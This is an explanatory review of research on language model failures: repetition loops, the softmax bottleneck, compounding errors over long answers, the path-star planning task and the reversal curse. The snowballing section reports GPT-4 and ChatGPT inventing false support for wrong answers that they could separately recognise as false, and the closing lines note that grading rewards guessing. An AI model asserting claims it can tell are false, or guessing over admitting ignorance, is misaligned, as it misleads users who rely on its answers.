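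Both results fit the gradient explanation, although each comes from single training runs of small models. Blocking the route also stops the other layers from learning features that would make copying easier, which could account for part of the lost gain. The evidence that the bottleneck slows learning is fairly good, but these experiments don't show that it makes a fully trained large model write false statements.

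### Four explanations of repetitive text

Older language models often got stuck repeating the same phrase. Researchers have blamed the decoding rule, the training objective, the training data and the softmax bottleneck.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* attributes repetitive text to decoding rules that search for the most probable text. Nucleus sampling produced better and more varied text from the same trained models, so the decoding rule matters. But Finlayson and colleagues note that newer models fall into loops less often than older ones under greedy decoding, so the rule alone isn't enough to cause loops.

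In 2019, Sean Welleck and colleagues blamed repetition on the next-token loss and added a penalty for giving probability to words already used. This "unlikelihood training" reduced repetition even under greedy decoding. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*, warn that it may discourage a model from repeating names it should repeat.

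Huayang Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that the main cause of repetitive output is repetition in the training data. Models trained with less attention to repeated words produced fewer loops, and the researchers suggested that unlikelihood training works for the same reason, by penalizing repetition in the data. Ordinary text contains many repeats for models to learn from. In FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, about 60% of tokens have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch.

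Chang and colleagues illustrate the softmax bottleneck with the prompt "I like tennis, baseball, golf, basketball, and". The next word should resemble the sports in the list without being one of them, which is hard for a single hidden vector to express. GPT-2's top choice was "tennis". With an output layer that scores words from the prompt separately, the top choices were "football", "volleyball" and "soccer". But with a mixture of softmaxes, which also breaks the rank limit, the top choice was still a word from the list, "baseball". Scoring the prompt's words separately may therefore have mattered more than breaking the rank limit.

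These explanations are compatible. A greedy loop needs a model that ranks the repeated word first and a decoding rule that always picks the top word, so changing either can break the loop. The softmax bottleneck is the weakest explanation for such loops, because in principle it doesn't change which word ranks first. In the invented language, the failing models couldn't keep repeating a symbol, which is the opposite problem.

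### Is there a link to hallucination?

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists the softmax among the causes of hallucination because it has trouble representing several equally relevant words. The closest experimental evidence comes from Chang and colleagues. Given a list of plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons, GPT-2 might continue with "I pick up the phone". Their modified output layers made GPT-2 more likely to choose an item from the list.

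They also fine-tuned models to summarize text and automatically tested whether the summaries agreed with the source. For T5-Small, the new output layer raised the score from 46.2% to 48.1% on one news collection and from 25.4% to 27.3% on another. For the larger BART-Large, one score rose by half a point and the other fell by 1.5 points. Copying more words from the source can also improve agreement with it, even if the bottleneck did not cause the original errors.

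Chang and colleagues also tried a few of their prompts on GPT-3.5. It was unlikely to complete the "pick up" sentence with "phone", but it still gave "woman" a probability of about 67% in the jester sentence. "King" was just as reasonable there, so the result shows a skewed choice between acceptable words rather than a false statement.

No published study appears to have tested whether the bottleneck causes factual hallucination in a current large model. One reason to doubt that it is the main cause is that many factual questions have just one right answer, and the survey describes the softmax as suited to contexts with one dominant next word. A model that gives the wrong birth date usually lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it, and a wider output layer wouldn't supply the fact.

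## Does next-token training cause failures of planning and long reasoning?

A language model writes one token at a time. Critics argue from this that errors accumulate over a long answer and that teacher forcing keeps a model from learning to plan, and they often treat these as one claim.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, separated the two claims because they call for different remedies. A program that checks each step and backs up after an error can help a model that has a good plan but makes mistakes while carrying it out, but not a model that never learned to plan.

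### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument on one slide. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, an answer is correct 37% of the time at 100 tokens, 13% at 200, and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded that models of this kind are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

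By the same formula, the chance of success drops to one half at a length of about $0.69/e$ tokens, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes this length ten times longer, so the formula sets no fixed limit on how long an output a better model could get right.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the same three assumptions that the Tower of Hanoi calculation needed: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun stated the second assumption himself, in a version of the slide that includes the words "assuming independence of errors". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes a fourth assumption, that every token matters equally.

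Independence matters less than it seems. Even when errors are related, the probability that every token is correct is exactly

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the chance of an error at token $t$ if all earlier tokens were correct. This product falls exponentially if $e_t$ stays the same and levels off above zero only if $e_t$ shrinks fast enough. What the model does after its first mistake makes no difference to the result, because the formula counts only answers without mistakes.

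Accuracy can fall more slowly with answer length if some tokens matter more than others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. If only those tokens could spoil an answer, a 1,000-token answer would contain 90 risky tokens. With a 1% error rate per token, it would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if any token could spoil it. If the share stayed at 9%, accuracy would still decay exponentially, but at about one-eleventh the rate. The decay would be slower than exponential only if the number of risky tokens grew more slowly than the answer, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but have not measured.

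Correction changes the picture most. Suppose a line of reasoning goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and the model puts a wrong one right with probability $r$. After many steps, the chance of being on the right track settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$ this is 91%, however long the reasoning gets. Miranda proposes testing a model of this kind against LeCun's formula but has not yet published results. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* also argues informally that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, then detect and correct the error.

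LeCun's definition of $e$ already allows for models repairing their mistakes. A mistake that later text can repair doesn't take the answer outside the set of correct ones, so $e$ includes only the errors that a model fails to repair. $e$ may therefore be far lower than the model's overall error rate, and the formula takes its value as given.

### Do a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes?

With teacher forcing, a model never practices continuing from its own errors. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. If it matters, a mistake in the text should make further mistakes more likely.

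Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time and answered 16.6% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT did so about 98% of the time and answered 39.9% correctly. The models then made up support for their wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

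When asked about these supporting claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false ones and ChatGPT 67%. The models had apparently made claims they could recognize as false because those claims fit the first word of their answer. The percentages may overstate this ability. In the test on prime numbers, "no" was the right answer to every check, so a model that tends to answer "no" would do well without doing any arithmetic.

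In LeCun's account, small random errors add up, whereas here the model makes one large mistake at the start because it answers before working through the problem. Asking it to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. Of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, about 95% contained snowballed claims. Raising the sampling temperature from zero made little difference.

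Later studies found the same tendency in longer texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that in the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest model, it was 2.85 times as likely. Some of that reflects topics the model knows nothing about. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was lower, rising from 1.08 to 1.71. Even these figures are correlations, and they may arise because hard facts cluster within an answer.

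*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models by placing wrong answers in the conversation, which lowered their performance by 10% to 62% on average. The models became more confident and often repeated the mistake they had seen, even though it had been picked at random from the answer options.

### Separating long inputs from earlier errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result,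 so the error rate must have risen after the first turn.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as they added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history, but errors still lowered their accuracy.

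When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. These models had also gone through next-token pretraining, so that training alone doesn't make a model repeat its errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may give less weight to earlier turns. Deleting earlier turns from the history also helped models that didn't reason first, which supports the second explanation.

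*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same Qwen3 models could keep a written counter going where they failed to keep the running total. The counter only needs 1 added at each step, while the total needs a lookup and a two-digit addition, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine when a model fails.

### How accuracy falls as tasks get longer

LeCun's slide cites 2023 work by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, who tested models on multi-step problems such as multiplication. They suggested that transformers lack the expressive power to compute functions made up of many smaller ones, which would be a limit on what the model can represent rather than an accumulation of errors.

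Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts from eight tasks, such as reversing a list or repeatedly multiplying by one number and adding another. A constant error rate per token fit the results poorly. In their model, small errors in attention build up over the length $c$ of the task, and the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. If the error can point in two directions, accuracy is

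$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ measures the noise and $e$ is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. The table compares this curve with LeCun's, with both set to 50% at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Errors that build up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

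The threshold curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly, which can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. The curve fit most of the results well, including results on repeated multiplication and addition, a task made of many small functions. The good fit is evidence against a hard limit on such tasks, at least for models that write out their reasoning.

But a good fit doesn't show that attention is the source of the errors. The formula fit about as well under a different assumption about how errors add up, and it failed completely on one task. The error rate can also jump at particular steps, as it did in Pushkin and Abbé's tests of Checker Jumping.

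The length of task that models can complete has grown quickly. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add up many dictionary entries in a single turn, and measured how many they could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in principle do parts of the sum in parallel, so it may not be a strict chain of 2,176 steps.

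Models still complete much shorter chains when the steps are harder. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each physical event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short chains. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps, but declined more gradually when the model used the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra was also more stable with the coding tool Codex CLI. Since a tool doesn't change how a model was trained, next-token training can't account for all of the decline.

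### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about training doesn't depend on length. Their task uses a graph in which several arms lead out from one start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from start to goal. In an example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, the start is 4, the goal is 7, and the three arms are:

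- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

A person can solve this by starting at 7 and working backward. Training with teacher forcing leads the model elsewhere:

1. To predict 2, the model sees the correct path so far, "4 8". Only one edge in the list leads out of 8, so the model can copy its other end without looking at the goal.
2. The same trick gives 7 after 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.
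3. To predict 8, the trick is no use, because three edges lead out of 4. The model has to work out which arm ends at 7.
4. Once the model has learned to copy, the later nodes teach it nothing more. Only the first choice is left to teach it to trace a whole arm.

Learning from the first choice alone is hard because a model that gets all but one of the operations right still does no better than guessing. If tracing an arm takes four operations and the model could try ten candidates for each, only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right node.

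The researchers trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large got the answer right. The node counts include the start node.

| Training method | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Standard | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
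| First choice only | 50.2% | 50.4% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Earlier answer tokens hidden | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Path written backward | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

With standard training, the model did no better than guessing. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way, so attention isn't the cause. To confirm that the models were copying, the researchers started them on a random arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end over 99% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

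Exposure bias can't explain the failure either. Given the correct first node, a small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any loss of accuracy. The model fails when choosing the first node, before any earlier mistakes of its own could affect its predictions.

Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training makes copying impossible, and GPT-2 Large then solved three of the five kinds of graph. This is good evidence that copying gets in the way, although the smaller models rarely learned anything with this method. In the row for the first choice alone, the model had no later nodes to copy and still failed, so the first choice is hard to learn even without copying. Copying does harm by using up the training signal that would have made that choice learnable.

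Writing the path backward worked best, even though it keeps both the next-token loss and teacher forcing. In that order, each node determines the next. The loss alone is therefore not enough to cause the failure, which also requires an answer whose hardest step comes first and whose later steps the model can copy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens when models learn to write stories, because an author may plan a twist before the scenes that lead up to it. They did not test this, and they say it's unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

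### What happens when the data changes but the objective stays?

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with small models, training each setup 11 times. The table shows how many runs learned the task for paths of five nodes.

| Setup | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each arm's edges kept together | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| The same, with the question before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
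| Two-way model, part of the path visible in training | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Two-way model, none of the path visible | 100% | 100% | 91% | 64% |

The first three rows use ordinary left-to-right models with teacher forcing. Keeping each arm's edges together made the task learnable, but it also created a new shortcut, since the model could find the right first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. The result shows that shuffling the edges contributes to the difficulty, but not that the model learned to plan.

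The last two rows use shuffled edges and a model in which every token can attend to every other. The model was also trained on several versions of each graph with different goals, which reduced overfitting. Giving this model randomly chosen parts of the correct path did no harm, and on graphs with five arms it did better than when it was given none. Frydenlund concluded that teacher forcing causes trouble only when combined with a left-to-right model.

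A second paper weakened even that conclusion. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got left-to-right models to learn the task with shuffled edges and the next-token loss. The standard version still failed, even on graphs of nine nodes, but several changes to the training examples worked on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens
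- choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on the original graphs

Hiding tokens partly undoes teacher forcing, so that result fits the original explanation. The changes to goals and lengths are harder to reconcile with it, because they work even though the model can still copy every node after the first. Frydenlund thinks they work because they give the model easier versions of the same problem. With a goal two steps away, the model can learn to trace two edges, then progress to longer paths.

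Frydenlund also found that the difficulty may lie in following a chain of shuffled edges rather than in planning. In one experiment, a model had to list the first node of each arm together with the node at its end. The model didn't have to choose an arm, yet it learned to solve the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

Given these results, much of the failure can be attributed to the training examples rather than the objective, but not all of it. None of the changes kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and a different objective can succeed on the original examples where the next-token loss fails. The next-token loss therefore looks like what Mackie calls an INUS condition of this failure, since it contributes to the failure only in combination with a certain kind of data.

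### Do other training objectives plan better?

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, so copying the next node is no longer enough. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this solved the path-star task where next-token training failed. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five arms of length five. The only model with a perfect score had learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear.

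*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict both the next token and its own next internal state. The trained model solved close to 100% of path-star problems for every graph shape tested. But on a collection of stories, methods that predict several tokens made the model clearly worse at predicting the next one.

Diffusion models start from masked or scrambled text and fill it in over several rounds, in no fixed order, so they can begin at the goal and work backward. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) attributes their success on the path-star task to this ability. Frydenlund's two-way models were trained similarly, by filling in hidden tokens, and learned the task in 91% to 100% of runs. But they did not seem to work backward, since they did just as well when they wrote the whole path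 in one step.

All these tests use small artificial graphs. If next-token training were the main reason language models plan badly, changing the objective should also help on ordinary benchmarks. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on a Korean language model, compares small models pretrained with either next-token or multi-token prediction under identical conditions. Multi-token prediction did better on some tests of multi-step reasoning and factual recall, while next-token prediction did clearly better on others, including ARC-Easy, PIQA and RACE.

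Next-token training doesn't prevent a model from representing information about later tokens, either. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which a probe on some of GPT-2's layers could predict likely tokens four positions ahead. Another study found little of this information in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. As with letter counts, a probe can't show whether the model uses the information.

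### Why improbable answers are harder

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) attributes a different weakness to next-word prediction. A model that learns to predict internet text has to learn which sequences of words are common. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that the probability of the text would affect accuracy even on tasks with a single right answer, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. A model should do better when the acronym spells a common word than when it looks like random letters. They also expected common inputs to help, though less than common outputs, and common tasks to be easier than rare ones.

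The same team retested this on OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task is, though in some tests it still did much better on common tasks. It also still did better when the right answer was probable. The default answer of "1" that Datta and colleagues saw in letter counting would fit the same account if "1" is the most common count in ordinary text.

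The explanation names two causes, the training objective and the training text, and these tests don't separate them. A model trained on the same text to predict several tokens at once might favor common phrases just as much. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare models trained on the same text with different objectives, or with the same objective on text in which the usually rare answers are common.

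## Why can a model learn "A is B" and not "B is A"?

The order in which a text states a fact can also limit what a model learns from it. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it didn't name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name. The usual explanation is that left-to-right prediction trains a model to get from A to B but not from B to A.

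### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them. One group of facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another put the description first, and a third appeared in both orders to show the models that such facts can be reversed. Each group had 30 facts, with 30 wordings per order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered new questions correctly after fine-tuning on these facts.

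| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training facts put the name before the description, prompting the model with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Smaller versions of GPT-3 behaved the same way, and training on a much larger dataset didn't help.

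Yet models can reverse a fact that is in their prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues put the whole celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. The failure therefore lies in what training stores in the weights, not in the model's ability to follow the logic.

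Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent's name from those pairs and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

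### Four explanations and what they predict

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blame left-to-right prediction. The probability of a text with two parts is the same in either order:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

Training on "A is B" fits only $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$, and a model can get that right while getting $P(A \mid B)$ wrong. If this is the whole cause, models that predict tokens in many orders should learn "B is A" from "A is B", and left-to-right models should not.

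A closely related explanation looks at what each training step changes. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a model with one layer. Let $Y_{B,A}$ be the score that A, as the input, gives to B as the next token. For the two-token text "A B", the loss is $L = -\log P(B \mid A)$, and

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -(1 - P(B \mid A)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} = 0$$

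Each training step raises the score for going from A to B and leaves the score for going back unchanged. If all scores start at zero, $P(A \mid B)$ stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, the same as a random guess. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports the failure in small transformers with various vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and position encodings. But the proof treats the two scores as independent. In a real model they come from shared weights, so one step could change both.

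Missing data could explain the failure in two ways. The training text may never state a particular fact in reverse, or it may contain too few reversed facts for the model to learn the general rule. The second explanation fits the evidence poorly. Berglund and colleagues' third group supplied examples of the rule, but they didn't help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models on 39,800 of 40,000 possible statements, leaving out only the reversed versions of 200 facts. Models trained with standard next-token prediction still scored near zero on those 200.

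Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that a model fails to connect its representation of a person in the input with its representation of the same person in the output. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term "binding" for joining such pieces into one concept. If they are right, a left-to-right model should reverse facts once it has a single representation of each person for both roles.

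### What happens when the training text includes reversals?

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a reversed copy of every training text but kept the next-token loss and the architecture the same. Reversing word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they also tried two other methods. One kept names intact, and the other cut the text into random segments and reversed only the order of the segments. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy on invented celebrities when the question reversed the order seen in training.

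| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed copies, random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Reversing single words or tokens gained only two or three points. The model apparently has to be trained to produce the whole answer in its normal word order, and only the long segments kept whole descriptions intact.

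Training on reversed biographies fixed only part of the failure, and models still couldn't name a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other details, so the model seems to associate the name with those details together rather than with each one separately. The researchers also pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text. Given a parent's name, the standard model named the celebrity child in at least one of ten attempts on 3.9% of questions. The best reverse-trained model did so on 10.4%.

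Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse the training sentences and draw inferences from them, then added the results to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuned on this expanded set, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on reversed celebrity questions as it had with the facts in its prompt.

Without the extra data, the model scored near zero at picking the right name from four options, where guessing would give 25%. It always chose names that it had learned to produce as answers during training. Part of the failure in this test therefore comes from a bias toward those names, in addition to any missing link between description and name.

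Plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer that eagles are birds because its training data also includes the fact that eagles have wings. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that, in a controlled study of invented relations, training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

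### What happens when a model predicts tokens in many orders?

Kitouni and colleagues changed the training objective to one that hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trains the model to fill them in. Over many examples, the model practices predicting every part of a text from every other part. They used a different architecture for this method, but got consistent results when they ran all the objectives on it.

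On a toy task with pairs of codes, a model trained left to right scored 100% forward and 0% backward, while one trained with the new objective scored 100% in both directions. Training by hiding a fixed share of tokens gave only 21% and 22%. One reason for these low scores is that a name can be longer than the stretch the model has to fill in, so part of the answer is always visible in training.

On invented biographies, models trained with the new objective recovered 68% of names from birth dates, compared with 0% for models trained left to right. Their backward accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. The gains were much smaller on questions about real Wikipedia passages. For models with 100 million parameters, the new objective raised backward accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%.

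Pretraining by filling in blanks also seems to help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed celebrity facts for GLM, a model pretrained this way, and 0% for Llama.

### Do diffusion models still show the failure?

Masked diffusion models use almost the same objective as Kitouni and colleagues' method, and they let every token attend to every other. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters, LLaDA, from scratch. When asked for the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, LLaDA was right 42.4% of the time and GPT-4o 34.3%. When asked for the line after, LLaDA was right 48.8% of the time and GPT-4o 82.7%. LLaDA's gap between the two directions is far smaller than GPT-4o's, mostly because LLaDA is worse at recalling the next line.

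Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned five models on facts stated in only one order. The table shows their accuracy on T-REx, a collection of facts about real entities, and on parent–child pairs.

| Model | Type | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed | Parent–child, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion, built from a left-to-right model | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
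| Llama 3.1 8B | Left-to-right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left-to-right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left-to-right, with reasoning training | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Newer left-to-right models of this size still have the problem. The table doesn't cover the largest commercial systems of 2026. The failure would be harder to notice in those systems because their training text probably contains common facts in both orders.

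The diffusion models still lose accuracy when a question reverses the trained order. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA on statements like "A's parent is B". The model then answered "Who is A's parent?" with 92.0% accuracy, but "Who is B's child?" with only 46.7%. Some of that drop probably comes from unfamiliar wording, which can lower accuracy as much as reversal does. LLaDA got only 24.5% right on "Whose child is A?", which asks for B just as "Who is A's parent?" does.

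He and colleagues also attribute 27% of errors to the model filling in names piece by piece. When they hid whole names at once and added some reversed facts and examples of inverse relations, accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose only to 49.8%.

Jeon and colleagues argue that the masking objective can't be the whole reason why diffusion models do better. Filling in "[blank] is B" trains a model to find A when B is on the right. In the reversed question, "B is [blank]", B is on the left, and the model has never practiced that arrangement. In their one-layer model, B adds this much to the score of A:

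$$\alpha \cdot Y_{A,B}$$

The attention weight $\alpha$ depends on B's position, but the stored association $Y_{A,B}$ does not if the position encoding affects only attention. Training on one arrangement can then carry over to the other.

In one test, three versions of a small diffusion model differed only in their position encoding. All three scored at least 98% in the trained order on sequences of ten tokens. In the reverse order, the version that adds a position signal to each token's vector scored 11.5%. RoPE, the encoding most current models use, scored 43.1%. ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores by distance, scored 99.8%. Architecture can therefore affect how much of the failure remains even when the objective and the data stay the same.

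### Left-to-right models that can reverse facts

Coda-Forno and colleagues kept left-to-right attention and the next-token loss but put a partly hidden copy of each fact before the full one. The model is given "[blank] is B" and then has to produce "A is B", so B is already in its context when it predicts A. With this method, Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, while standard training stayed near zero. On comparisons between nonsense words, it scored only 16.7%.

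Wang and Sun went further, training without hidden copies or reversed versions of the tested facts. They gave each person a single embedding instead of a name made of tokens, and trained standard left-to-right transformers on facts stated in both directions for one set of people and in one direction for another. On the missing reversals, the models' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the test questions.

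When each person had a two-token name instead, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every depth tested. This supports the binding explanation, since the objective stayed the same and the training data still contained many examples of reversal. Training a model to predict its internal representation of a person, instead of the name, restored much of the ability. But this method worked less well in deeper models and when many people shared a first or last name, and the researchers had to supply the position of each name. Nobody has yet shown that it works on ordinary text.

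### Why several different fixes can all work

Left-to-right training is neither necessary nor sufficient for reversal failures. Diffusion models aren't trained left to right but can still fail, as the 11.5% score shows, and Wang and Sun's models succeeded despite left-to-right training. Ordinary language models fail almost completely because left-to-right training is combined with text that states a fact in one order and a model that doesn't carry the association over to the other.

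Most of the fixes train the model to predict A when B is already visible, which the original training did not. Reversing the text does this by changing the data, and masking does it by changing the objective. Coda-Forno and colleagues confirmed that this matters by training masked models that never had to fill in A. Accuracy in the reverse direction fell to 0% on all three datasets they tried, from as high as 100%, even though these models could attend in both directions. Wang and Sun's single embeddings work differently, by letting the model use what it learns about a person in one role when that person appears in the other.

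A model trained on a fact in both directions seems to store it twice, rather than as one fact it can use either way. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' successful models, the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. A more complex link could still exist, but separate storage is the simplest explanation.

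## Do pretraining and grading explain why models hallucinate?

A model that has learned a fact in only one direction could answer the reversed question with "I don't know", but models often make something up instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

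The explanation is that pretraining leads a base model to state falsehoods about facts it has no way of working out, and that later training doesn't remove the habit because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. The first claim rests on a theorem, and the second on simple arithmetic and an argument about how developers use test scores.

### From judging statements to writing them

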